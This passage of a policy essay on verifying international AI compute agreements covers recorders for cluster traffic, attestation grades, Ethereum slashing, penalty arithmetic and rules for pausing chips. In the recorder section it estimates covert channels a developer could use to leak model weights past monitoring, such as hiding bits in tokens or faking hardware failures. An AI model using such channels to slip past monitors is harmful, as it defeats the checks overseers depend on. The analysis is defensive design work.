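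The Prover can also limit how much information each test releases. The strictest limit is a one-bit answer, yes or no. Even 1,000 of these answers would release only 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. Longer answers would help an investigator more, but Baker and colleagues caution that a few kilobytes might already reveal an algorithm or some training data. A single bit can be sensitive too, for instance if it reveals whether a model was trained on military records. The two sides should therefore agree on the tests as well as the length of the answers. If the Prover knows which test will run, it can calculate the expected answer and check that the test releases nothing else.

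Some questions need a human reader. Baker and colleagues propose widening access in stages, beginning with the Prover's employees who know the work in question. An employee would read the Prover's declarations on a screen in a supervised room, with representatives of both sides present but unable to see the screen. The Verifier would know that the employee had read the declarations, and the Prover would know that the Verifier had not. If this did not resolve the matter, more people could gain access, and as a last resort the Verifier's staff could read the code. At that point the Prover would have lost its confidentiality, so the Verifier should have to explain why the earlier stages were not enough. The employees also depend on the Prover for their jobs, so one who finds a problem may be afraid to report it.

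### Recording traffic without a trusted processor

All of this assumes that the evidence is authentic. The Prover can claim that a recording device built by the Verifier was faulty or designed to spy, and the Verifier can claim that one built by the Prover left things out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a recorder that avoids this dispute.

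The device sits on every data link between an AI cluster and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the original data. The hashes travel through an optical fiber with a passive splitter, which divides the light between two paths and does no computing. The Prover therefore gets a copy of everything the Verifier receives, and can check that each hash is correct and that nothing else is going out. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can observe what those processors send.

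Either side might also hide messages in technical details of the traffic, such as arbitrary numbers in the packet headers. The device replaces those numbers with random ones that neither side can choose. To generate the random numbers, each side commits to a secret number, both then reveal their secrets, and the device combines them. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that neither side can signal through timing.

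Months later, the Verifier can pick a hash and require the Prover to send the matching data to a separate, secure facility for replay. The Verifier doesn't have to check every hash. A random sample of 3,200 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record, even if only one in 1,000 were false.

The main benefit in a dispute is that both sides have the same record from the start. A Prover who sees a wrong hash can object at once, and will find it hard to claim months later that the recorder was broken if they said nothing at the time.

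The hashes can leak secrets if they cover too little text. A language model often sends its answer one token at a time, and there are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the Verifier could hash them all and look up each hash to find its token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

The device is meant to stop the Prover from secretly getting the results of undeclared training out of the cluster. It does not detect the training itself, and it is not yet certain to keep the results in. Because replay tolerates small differences in a model's answers, a Prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage. A Prover could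 also send messages by faking hardware failures and choosing when each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

The proposal has not yet been demonstrated in hardware. It depends on guards or cameras to ensure that no other cable leaves the building, and it needs other systems to perform the replay.

### Counting again after a gap

Sometimes the records have a gap that neither side can fill. Nuclear inspectors have a routine for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals and cameras to keep track of nuclear material between visits. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors can no longer assume that all the material is still there. According to Baker and colleagues, the agency commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing the physical inventory, which the IAEA itself calls "time consuming and costly".

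The inspectors count the containers again, weigh them and measure what is inside. They then compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant began with 500 kg, received 100 kg and shipped 80 kg, and a new count finds 517 kg, which leaves 3 kg unaccounted for. If the measurements are typically off by 2 kg, this could easily be measurement error, but a gap of 20 kg could not. The new count also gives both sides an agreed starting point, so the old gap does not cast doubt on every later inspection.

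Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each has a serial number. But a recount would only show that the chips are still there, so the Verifier would also have to account for how the chips were used during the gap. Over 60 days, 5,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days. If the declared run accounts for 230,000 of them, and repairs and documented idle time for another 25,000, then 45,000 are unaccounted for. An undeclared run at the limit would need about 115,000. Even if the company had used all the missing time for secret training, it could not have reached the limit on these chips during the gap.

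This kind of accounting can clear a company without revealing what its chips did, but only if the gap is short or the fleet is small. With 50,000 chips, the same proportion of missing time would be enough for almost four runs at the limit.

### Three inspections or seven

Technical methods cannot settle a dispute unless the parties have agreed on who may use them and when. The nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s failed partly for this reason. Seismic stations could detect many underground explosions from abroad, but analysts could not always tell a small nuclear test from an earthquake by its seismic signals. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious events, but the Soviet Union saw inspections as an opportunity for spying.

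In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. The United States had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven in early 1963, but the two sides got no closer. They also had not agreed on how an inspection would work, including how large an area the inspectors could search.

The number of inspections may have mattered less than the argument over it suggested. If one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year was a secret test and inspectors picked sites at random, three inspections would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Better seismic evidence about which tremors to inspect could have made more difference than four extra visits.

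In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory. Underground testing remained legal, and both superpowers continued it for decades. Governments that cannot agree on how to investigate ambiguous AI evidence might also end up with a narrower rule.

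### The Standing Consultative Commission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union instead created a permanent body to discuss ambiguous findings. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles, established the Standing Consultative Commission. Each side appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. They kept their discussions private, so a government could explain an embarrassing mistake without publicity.

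In an early case, the United States suspected that new underground silos at Soviet missile sites were for additional missiles, which a related agreement prohibited. The Soviet delegation said that they were launch-control centers. The United States kept watching and eventually accepted this explanation as more evidence became available. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that made American silos hard to see from space. The United States replied that the shelters protected construction work from the weather, and later made them smaller.

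Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study of arms control by Krass, which argues that such a commission should deal with ambiguities promptly and be "entirely on the side of preserving agreements". That attitude helps when both sides hope to find an innocent explanation, but the commission had no neutral member and could not overrule either government. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet Union insisted it was for tracking objects in space. The commission could not resolve the dispute, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

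An AI agreement could use a similar body to handle requests for clarification, but it would need another procedure for disputes that discussion doesn't settle.

### What to agree before the first failure

An agreement needs to name its referee in advance, because after a failure each side will judge candidates by how they are likely to rule. The choice matters a great deal for questions of cause and breach, but little for purely computational questions, because anyone with access to the evidence can repeat the disputed operation and easily expose a referee who lied about it. In arbitration, each side commonly appoints one panel member, and those two choose a third. Preventing powerful states from controlling such a panel is a separate problem.

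The parties should divide the evidence so that neither can change it alone. Cankaya and colleagues' arrangement does this well, since the Verifier keeps the hashes and the Prover keeps the data. They estimate that storing a year of traffic from 100,000 chips would cost the Prover about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data for perhaps only a few days if no discrepancy appears. This protects customers but would make later challenges impossible, so the agreement has to set a minimum retention period. After a notice of failure, neither the Verifier nor the Prover should delete related records.

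Deadlines should reflect how long the work takes. A Prover can resend a signed report within hours but may need days to retrieve and rerun a training segment. In TAO, a party that misses a deadline loses that round, and a result becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. These rules are reasonable for paying a cloud provider, but in AI oversight they would treat a late reply as proof of a false calculation and permanently clear a violation that stayed hidden until the deadline passed. It would be safer to treat lateness as a procedural breach, as with other missing proofs, and to let the Verifier reopen a case if new evidence appears.

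The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a useful model for deadlines, although it has never entered into force. Its executive council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, which at least 30 members would have to approve. Inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request.

The experts may still disagree, and a majority vote is less reliable if the two experts whom the parties appointed always support their own side. If three independent experts are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. With two partisan appointees, the third expert decides every case, and the panel is right only 80 percent of the time. The experts should publish the reasons for their disagreement and say which further test would resolve it. If no such test exists, the Verifier has not met its burden of persuasion, and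 the panel should record the violation as "not established" rather than declare the Prover compliant.

### One failed attestation from notice to finding

Suppose the 40 chips fail their check on a Monday. The Verifier sends the company a notice listing their serial numbers, the hashes they reported and the version of the reference list. In it, the Verifier describes the firmware as unknown and makes no claim about what the chips computed. From then on, the company may not reinstall the firmware on the chips or send them away, and both sides must keep their logs.

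By Wednesday the referee has repeated the comparison. The signatures are valid, and the manufacturer confirms that it never published firmware with that hash. The company does not contest this, so both sides accept that the check ran correctly.

The company then explains that a technician installed a version of the firmware without logging because the logger was slowing the declared run. The following week, an inspector reads the firmware directly from several of the chips, and it matches a file the technician created 20 days before the check. The technician confirms the account in an interview. The panel agrees that the change was deliberate but splits on whether the managers knew about it, so it records their knowledge as not established.

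The Verifier still wants to know whether the company was hiding an undeclared run. In the jointly controlled data center, it repeats a 1,000-step segment of the declared run from the same 20 days, and its result falls outside the tolerance. Ten rounds of halving narrow the disagreement to one step, and comparing the operations in that step narrows it to one matrix multiplication. The referee runs the multiplication and gets the company's answer. The Verifier's staff find that their machine has an outdated mathematical library, and after they replace the library, the segment passes.

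This supports the company's record of the declared run, but not its claim that these 40 chips worked on it. The Verifier therefore calculates how much other computation the chips could have done. In 20 days, 40 chips provide 800 chip-days, or about 0.7 percent of what a run at the limit would need. A larger undeclared run would have required thousands of other chips. The Verifier inspects a sample of the remaining 4,960 chips and finds that the company's transcript accounts for every hash.

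Five weeks after the notice, the panel publishes its findings. The attestation check was correct. A technician deliberately disabled the logging, which breaches the rule on approved firmware. The 40 chips could not have carried out a run above the limit on their own, and the panel has found no evidence that they were part of a larger run.

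## Responses that increase with the evidence

In the case of the 40 chips, the company should be held responsible for the disabled logging, but it should not be penalized for an undeclared run that nobody has shown to exist. A graduated response makes this possible by ordering measures by severity and tying each one to a stated level of evidence.

For each measure, an agreement has to state what evidence justifies it, how much it may harm an innocent Prover, whether it can be undone, and who may order it. A measure that would do little harm to an innocent Prover needs little evidence. An irreversible measure needs more evidence than an equally harmful one that can be undone. More severe measures should also require more senior approval, since the official who runs the daily checks can reasonably ask a question but should not be able to shut down a data center.

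### Five responses to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues list five responses to an ambiguous finding, in roughly increasing order of severity. They do not specify how much evidence each requires or when most of them should end. An agreement could fill in those terms as follows:

| Response | Evidence required | Cost and reversibility | Who may order it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
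| Request for clarification | Any failed or missing proof | Staff time, no lasting effect | The Verifier's staff | The Prover gives an answer that the Verifier can check, or misses the deadline |
| Focused investigation | A failure that the answer does not explain | Extra tests and visits, little lasting effect | The Verifier's director | The tests find a cause, or would probably have found a violation |
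| More intrusive verification | A serious failure that ordinary tests cannot explain | Nobody can take back a revealed secret | A panel, with the Prover's consent | The agreed question has an answer |
| Precautionary pause | Signs of a grave violation that may still be going on | Nobody can recover the lost computing time | Several parties jointly | A fixed date, unless the same parties renew it |
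| Partial penalty or threat | Repeated failures that a second test has confirmed | Money can be repaid, lost business usually cannot | An independent panel | The Prover pays, or a set period passes without another failure |

When the Verifier asks for clarification, the Prover's answer commits it to an explanation. If the company says a technician installed the firmware on March 3, the Verifier can compare that date with the building's entry records. An answer that nobody can check should not close the case, even if it sounds plausible.

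In a focused investigation, the Verifier applies its usual methods more intensively to one site, organization or group of employees. For example, it might interview more people or inspect more chips. In the earlier example of a secret run hidden among 100,000 chips, tripling a monthly sample of 63 chips would reduce the chance of missing the run from about one in ten to one in 1,000. Baker and colleagues argue that such an investigation always resolves some of the ambiguity, because it either finds clearer evidence or doesn't. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the tests were likely to expose a violation, so the Verifier should decide in advance what chance of missing one it will accept. Provers also have a reason to maintain their equipment and records, since careless ones will face more of these expensive investigations.

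More intrusive verification can reveal the contents of code or training data, which ordinary tests are designed to keep secret. The stages of access described earlier limit how much the Verifier learns at once. Although this measure comes before a pause on the list, it is more drastic in one respect, because a company can restart its chips after a pause but cannot undo the disclosure of an algorithm.

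A pause reveals very little by itself. The Verifier can be sure that no violation is continuing on the declared clusters, but not on clusters it doesn't know about. A pause is also expensive. At $2 an hour for an H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, stopping 5,000 chips would cost $240,000 a day and stopping 100,000 would cost $4.8 million. A month's pause could cost an innocent company more than a moderate fine. A pause and a penalty need different kinds of evidence, because a pause is justified by the possibility that harm is still occurring, while a penalty depends on what the Prover has already done. Deciding when to start a pause before the facts are known is a separate problem.

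A Prover might break the rule in small steps, each leaving evidence too weak to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such evidence by imposing part of the normal penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. This makes the strategy less profitable. But if the evidence suggests a 50 percent chance of guilt and the Verifier imposes half the fine, a guilty Prover pays too little, while an innocent one is fined for something it didn't do. It would be fairer to add up the evidence across incidents, as the running test for leaked weights does, and penalize the Prover only when the total is strong.

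Baker and colleagues also recommend caution with mechanisms that both detect and punish violations, such as a chip that stops working when its proof fails. They mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement as one safeguard. Without this, a single software error could move a case from the first row of the table to the fourth before anyone had questioned the Prover.

### Graded results in attestation

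Engineers already design attestation systems to report more than pass or fail. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for the results. The document, a draft from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force, separates the software that appraises a machine from the "relying party", which decides how to respond. The relying party might, for example, refuse a connection or allow it at a reduced speed.

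The appraiser grades up to eight aspects of the machine, such as its hardware, configuration and running programs. Each grade is a number in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | The appraiser makes no claim | Too little evidence (0), evidence it cannot interpret (1), a malfunction in the appraiser (−1) |
| Affirming | The appraiser vouches for this aspect | An approved configuration (2) |
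| Warning | The appraiser has found a concern | A known vulnerability (32), an unrecognized program in memory (33) |
| Contraindicated | The appraiser considers this aspect untrustworthy | Hardware or firmware that it should recognize but does not (97), failed cryptographic validation (99) |

If the appraiser breaks down, the machine does not get a bad grade. The draft also treats insufficient evidence the same as no claim. Both choices would suit AI oversight, where a fault in the Verifier's server should not count against the Prover. A relying party that refuses a connection should also tell the machine why, so that an honest operator knows what to fix.

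The most severe tier, however, includes failures with innocent causes. The 40 chips with unknown firmware would probably receive a 97, whether a technician had made a mistake or somebody was hiding a training run. A report damaged by one flipped bit would fail its signature check and receive a 99. These grades are reasonable for deciding whether to connect to a machine, because a refusal does little harm and the machine can try again, but they would be a poor basis for a fine. An AI agreement could use the tiers to decide how urgently to ask questions, and determine guilt in the later stages.

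Chip makers also grade machines that are merely behind on maintenance. Intel reports whether a processor's firmware and software are up to date, need a settings change, need protective changes to the customer's own software, or lack the latest security fixes. When Intel publishes a fix, its attestation service applies the new standard immediately, but cloud companies need time to install it across their fleets. Intel therefore calls any status other than "UpToDate" relatively common after a fix.

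Even a fully patched machine may not receive the status "UpToDate", because Intel also takes the machine's settings into account. For one vulnerability, Intel marks a machine "ConfigurationNeeded" if hyper-threading, which lets a processor core run two tasks at once, is switched on. A rule that accepted only "UpToDate" would fail many machines whose operators had done nothing wrong.

In one of Intel's sample policies, the customer accepts an out-of-date machine if its security level is dated less than seven months ago. In another, the customer refuses machines affected by particular security flaws. An AI agreement would need both kinds of rule, because a seven-month grace period may be acceptable for a flaw that only exposes the company's own data but is far too long for one that lets the company forge its training logs.

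### Silence and contradiction on Ethereum

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has automatically penalized failed cryptographic messages for years. Computers called validators vote on which new blocks of transactions to accept. A validator's owner deposits at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency, and loses some of it if the validator performs badly.

An Ethereum validator votes about every 6.4 minutes. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator that misses the two main parts of a vote loses the reward for them and pays an equal penalty. The penalty is about 0.00001 ETH per missed vote, calculated from figures in eth2book.info's *Slashing* for a network of 500,000 validators.

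A validator that signs two contradictory votes or blocks faces "slashing", in which the network destroys part of its deposit and expels it. For a validator with 32 ETH, the immediate loss was 1 ETH until the network changed its rules on May 7, 2025 (Modali and Natale, 2025, *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*). Ethereum's current specification sets it at 1/4,096 of the balance, or about 0.0078 ETH. Many guides still give the old figure, and the documentation page contains both. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists the successive amounts as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 0.0078 ETH.

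The immediate loss now equals the penalties for only about three and a half days offline. Expulsion costs more because it takes about 36 days, and the validator keeps paying penalties for missed votes throughout. With 500,000 validators, those penalties add about 0.083 ETH, for a total of roughly 0.09 ETH. The daily penalty is smaller when there are more validators.

Halfway through the 36 days, the network applies a further penalty that depends on how many other validators it has slashed at around the same time:

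correlation penalty = min(B, 3SB / T)

Here B is the validator's balance, S is the total balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and T is the total balance of all active validators. Each slashed validator would lose 3 percent of its deposit if the slashed validators together held 1 percent of the total, and all of it if they held a third. A group holding a third could do serious damage, because the network needs the votes of validators with two-thirds of the deposits to finalize a block.

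Benjamin Edgington writes on eth2book.info that, as far as anyone can determine, almost every slashing resulted from an operator running the same keys on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. He knows of one exception, an attack on a service that helps validators build blocks. This record casts doubt on the documentation's claim that contradictory messages are very hard to send by accident and signify malicious intent. Edgington considered the old 1 ETH penalty unduly harsh on small operators who had made a mistake.

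Forty validators were slashed in two incidents on September 10, 2025. SSV Labs, which makes software for running validators, reports in its *Post-Mortem* (2025) that its monitoring detected the larger incident, involving 39 validators, at 13:17. The company traced the validators to one group and contacted their owner, Ankr. Ankr shut down the affected systems at 13:45, and at 15:44 it confirmed that a maintenance mistake had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV's system. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashings to operator error. Finding the cause took less than two and a half hours, but the network had already imposed the penalty. In the other incident, SSV Labs found no evidence that its software had signed twice, and it was still seeking an explanation from the validator's owner.

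Faults that only stop a validator from voting cost less. Solstice (2026) reported that a problem during an update in December 2025 caused roughly 100 to 500 validators to miss votes for 6 hours and 35 minutes, costing an estimated 1.08 ETH in total, or 0.002 to 0.011 ETH each. In April 2026 a corrupted database stopped another operator's validators from voting. *[Post-Mortem] Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident* (2026) reports 0.98 ETH in missed rewards and no slashing.

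Ethereum's approach would need two changes before anyone used it in AI oversight. The first is the rising penalty for silence suggested earlier. A validator's contradictory messages are already public when somebody reports them, so the validator gains nothing by staying silent. An AI company, however, may still be holding the record that contradicts its declaration. The penalty could start low, but it would eventually have to exceed the penalty for the violation that the record might prove. Ethereum does something similar when so many validators are offline that the network cannot finalize blocks. It drains the deposits of the inactive validators until the active ones again hold two-thirds of the total.

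Adopting Ethereum's correlation penalty would also be a mistake. It punishes offenses more heavily when many happen at once, because that may indicate an attack. Simultaneous failures in a data center often come from a bad firmware update, so the penalty would fall hardest on operators who did not cause the bug. Ethereum's designers partly answer this objection by pointing out that the penalty encourages operators to use different software, so that one bug cannot affect everyone. AI companies have less choice, because most large clusters use chips and firmware from a few suppliers.

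### A reboot at a safe time

A system can tolerate a high rate of false alarms if each one has little consequence. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, August 2026) proposes such a system for cars, whose small computers control functions such as braking and acceleration. Malware in one of these computers could be deadly, but so could restarting the brake controller on a highway.

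The system divides the repair into two parts. Each computer regularly checks a random portion of its own firmware, and if the check fails, its storage immediately restores the last good version without interrupting the car. The malicious program keeps running in memory until the computer reboots, and the car's main controller decides when a reboot is safe.

Neighboring computers alert the main controller to the problem. At regular intervals, one computer has to broadcast a secret code, which a protected part of its processor releases only if all its self-checks have passed since the last reboot. The neighbors raise an alarm if they do not receive the expected code. A neighbor that has failed its own self-check suppresses its alarm, because malware on that neighbor could have altered the code.

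A false alarm can still occur if a neighbor is infected and its self-checks have not yet caught the infection. The chance of this is at most

1 − (p₁ × p₂ × ...)

where each p is the probability that an infected neighbor has been caught. With two infected neighbors and a 90 percent chance of having caught each, the limit is 1 − 0.81, or 19 percent. Dafoe and colleagues accept this because the only consequence is that a healthy computer reboots at a safe time. Their formula covers only false alarms caused by malware. It leaves out lost messages and hardware faults, which would be the main innocent causes in a data center.

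A prototype with six Raspberry Pi computers restored firmware in about 1.3 seconds. It does not solve the harder problem of deciding when a reboot is safe, which is left to car manufacturers.

A Verifier could handle a suspect AI chip in much the same way. The company would remove the chip from the training run after the next scheduled save of the model's weights, so it would lose almost no work. An inspector should copy the chip's firmware before anyone restores it, because restoring it would erase the evidence of what the chip had been running.

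### Confirming before penalizing

Penalties cannot always be this mild, since they also have to deter violations. Suppose that a violation lasts one day and is worth 10 units to the Prover. A daily check detects it with probability d = 0.5 and falsely accuses an honest Prover with probability f = 0.01. The Prover expects to lose by cheating only if the penalty P satisfies

dP > 10

so P must exceed 20. (The exact figure is 20.4, because a Prover who complies still runs a 1 percent risk of a false accusation.) An honest operator then pays an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per check, or 73 a year. That is more than seven times what a cheat would gain from one violation, and an honest company might reasonably refuse to join the agreement.

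Suppose the Verifier runs a second test before penalizing anyone, and it confirms 90 percent of true detections and clears 95 percent of false alarms. The overall detection rate falls to 0.45, so the penalty has to rise to about 22. But the false-accusation rate falls much further, to 0.0005, so the honest operator's cost falls to about 4 a year.

| | One test | With a second test | With a second test, if innocent faults repeat half the time |
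|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty needed to deter | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| False penalties per honest operator per year | 3.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Annual cost to an honest operator | 73 | 4 | 41 |

The annual cost of the penalties is 365 × 10 × f/d, so it depends on the ratio of false accusations to true detections. Any second test that clears a larger share of false alarms than of real violations reduces this cost. An honest operator would need about 3.7 second tests a year. Together they save about 69 units, so they are worthwhile if each one costs less than about 19 units. Much of the benefit disappears if the second test is prone to the same faults as the first, as the last column shows.

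Confirming failures also matters when the Verifier threatens a penalty. Suppose the Verifier lets a first failure pass but warns that it will penalize another within a year. If unconfirmed failures count and occur at random, about 97 percent of honest operators will have another failure within the year, so for most of them the warning is practically a delayed penalty. If only confirmed failures count, the share falls to about 17 percent.

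The calculation assumes that the Prover can pay the penalty and that somebody can make it do so. If the largest penalty an agreement can impose is 15, that penalty will not deter this violation at a detection rate of 0.5, and the Verifier would have to raise the overall detection rate above about two-thirds. For a state that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model, there may be no sufficient penalty, and the agreement would have to rely on making the violation hard to carry out.

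### Retaliation after an error

When two governments check each other, either can punish a violation by breaking the rule in return. Game theorists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains in any one round by breaking the rule, but both do better over time if both comply. A well-known strategy is tit for tat, which starts by complying and then copies what the other side did in the previous round.

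A single false alarm can start a long cycle of retaliation between two governments that both play tit for tat. Suppose both comply, but government A's check wrongly indicates that B cheated. In the next round, A retaliates while B complies. B then retaliates, while A returns to compliance because it saw B comply. They keep alternating until another error interrupts the cycle. If errors are rare and random, each government complies only about half the time in the long run, even though neither wanted to cheat first.

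Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested remedies for noise in computer tournaments where players sometimes made a move they did not intend. A generous version of tit for tat, which overlooked 10 percent of the other side's defections, did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. In the example above, that much generosity would end the cycle after ten rounds on average. A "contrite" version did even better against players that had adapted to errors. A contrite player that defects by mistake does not strike back when the other side retaliates.

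Generosity lets an opponent who always cheats get away with it 10 percent of the time. It also doesn't help the honest operator in the penalty example. If the Verifier randomly forgave 10 percent of all failures, the penalty would have to rise to 22 to deter cheating, and the honest operator would still lose 73 a year. Random forgiveness spares guilty and innocent Provers at the same rate, while a second test mostly spares the innocent. Forgiveness is therefore most useful for ending a cycle of retaliation when no further test is available.

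Contrition also depends on the kind of error. In Wu and Axelrod's tournaments, the mistake was in the move itself, and both players could see it. The technician's unapproved firmware is a mistake of this kind, and the company can admit it and accept the consequence. After a false alarm, B knows it complied and regards A's retaliation as unprovoked, so it has nothing to be contrite about. The governments could avoid this misunderstanding by examining the failed check together before either retaliates.

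*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak, and the firms can never find out which happened. Whenever the price falls below a set trigger, they compete normally for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

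If the trigger and the period are well chosen, no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can all work out that nobody cheated, yet they have to go through with the price war, because a firm that expected forgiveness would start to overproduce. Honest parties may therefore have to bear some punishment if the signals are noisy and nobody can investigate them.

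This is the strongest argument against a Verifier that always accepts an innocent explanation, but it depends on the firms being unable to investigate. A Verifier that can inspect chips and rerun work should be able to reserve automatic penalties for cases that remain unexplained. Those penalties should still be limited in length, because an indefinite penalty would end cooperation over what may have been a false alarm.

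### Management or enforcement

The right strictness for the whole scale depends partly on why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that most violations are not deliberate. Treaty language is often ambiguous, some governments lack the capacity to do what they promised, and large changes take time. Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, and states seldom use them. On this managerial view, a treaty body should publish information, clarify the rules, settle disputes and help members comply.

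The false-alarm estimates given earlier support this view in AI oversight. If violations are rare, most failed proofs come from honest operators, who need a repair or a software update. Harsh penalties would also encourage them to hide their faults, and an operator's own report of a bug can be more useful than another failed check. Ethereum's slashings appear to fit this pattern, since nearly all of them followed mistakes that better maintenance would have prevented.

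Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, object that compliance may be high because the rules are easy to follow. States tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, and these "shallow" treaties need little enforcement. A "deep" treaty requires states to change their behavior a lot, so they gain more by breaking it and deterring them takes a larger punishment. Good results from managing shallow treaties are therefore weak evidence that management would work for deep ones.

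The same objection applies to the Ethereum record. Deliberate attacks may be rare because few people want to attempt them, or because attackers would lose their whole deposits in any attack large enough to succeed. The list of past slashings doesn't show which explanation is correct, so a Verifier who relied on it to remove the heaviest penalties would be taking a considerable risk.

A rule that stopped companies or states from training their most capable models would be deep in this sense. If a violation were worth 50 units instead of 10, the necessary penalty would rise from 22 to 111, and the annual cost to an honest operator would rise from 4 to 20, even with the second test. Anyone who accepts the enforcement view therefore has more reason to avoid punishing honest mistakes, which is the main concern of the managerial view. Governments that want a strict rule on training will have to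 agree on heavy penalties and pay for good confirmation tests.

The two views disagree most about a Prover that keeps failing. A managerial body would offer more help, while an enforcer would suspect the Prover of exploiting its patience. The Verifier can test whether the Prover lacks capacity by supplying the help and setting a deadline. If a company's reports are missing because of a defective driver, they should arrive once it installs a working one. If reports are still missing from chips where the Verifier's own engineers have confirmed that the new driver works, lack of capacity is no longer a good explanation, and the Verifier has grounds to move to a focused investigation.

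## Time pressure and the risk of escalation

A focused investigation takes time, and a government that fears a secret training run may not want to wait for the result. The case for acting at once has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A violation could produce a lasting advantage or a dangerous system within days.
2. An inquiry takes longer than that.
3. A pause can be reversed.
4. The Verifier should therefore pause the chips first and investigate afterwards.

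### How much can happen in a few days

A violation can do harm sooner if it uses more chips. A run at the limit of 10^25 operations needs about 115,000 chip-days at the full speed assumed earlier.

| Chips without a valid proof | Time needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 40 | Nearly 8 years |
| 5,000 | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 500,000 | Under 6 hours |

The first premise is therefore plausible for a very large fleet but false for a few racks. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves time for most tests. A small failure can still be urgent if the chips may belong to a larger run that began weeks ago and is nearly finished.

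Finishing a run also doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage, because the developer still has to test and deploy the model while its rivals keep working. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led China by at least a year. If he was right, three days would hardly change the gap. They would matter more if AI systems did most AI research, since a small lead might then grow quickly.

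The premise is most convincing when a model's weights may be leaving the building, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

### What an inquiry can learn in time

A full inquiry can easily take longer than a few days. In the example of the 40 chips, the panel published its findings after five weeks. But to decide on a pause, the Verifier needs only a better estimate of how likely a violation is. It can request a new attestation in seconds, look for a single flipped bit in minutes, and often test the declared software on a clean machine the same day. In the larger Ethereum incident of September 2025, the operator confirmed the cause in under two and a half hours.

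Other questions, such as what a manager knew, may take weeks of interviews to answer. A pause helps little with those, because stopping the chips does not change what managers know. A pause also cannot prevent a training run that has already ended, although it might stop the company from using the result.

### What a pause costs

At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, pausing 100,000 chips for three days costs $14.4 million in lost computing time. A training run can resume from its last saved copy, so an orderly pause wastes little completed work.

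Chips that serve users are harder to pause. If a hospital relies on a model to read scans, restarting the model days later does not help the patients who needed it during the pause. Stopping a large site abruptly can also disturb the power grid. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (North American Electric Reliability Corporation, 2025) describes a July 2024 incident in which data-center demand suddenly fell by about 1,500 megawatts and grid operators had to intervene.

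A pause can also do political harm. Competitors keep training in the meantime, and a government that halts its chips at a rival's request may find it hard to refuse the next request. The pause's effects on the hardware are reversible, but its other effects may not be.

### A rule for pausing

The Verifier can compare the two possible mistakes. It should pause the chips if

pH > (1 − p)C

where p is the probability of a violation, H is the harm that the pause would prevent if there is one, and C is the cost of the pause if the Prover has complied. H and C must be in the same units.

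Suppose p is 2 percent and the pause lasts three days at a cost of 1 a day. The pause is then justified only if

H > 0.98 × 3 / 0.02 = 147

Of 50 such cases, one would be a violation and 49 false alarms. The 49 innocent Provers would lose three days each, or 147 days in total, so preventing the one violation has to be worth at least that much.

H includes only harm that this pause would prevent. If there is an even chance that a violator would move the work to chips the Verifier doesn't know about, the harm at stake has to be twice as large, at 294.

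The rule gives absurd results if a government treats every possible violation as a catastrophe. With H at 10 million, a one-in-three-million chance of a violation would justify a three-day pause. The 10,000 servers discussed earlier produce about one false alarm a day even if every operator complies. If each alarm stopped the whole fleet for three days, the fleet would run for an average of one day between pauses and stand idle about three-quarters of the time. No government would stay in such an agreement for long, and C should include the harm of losing the agreement.

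### When new evidence is due tomorrow

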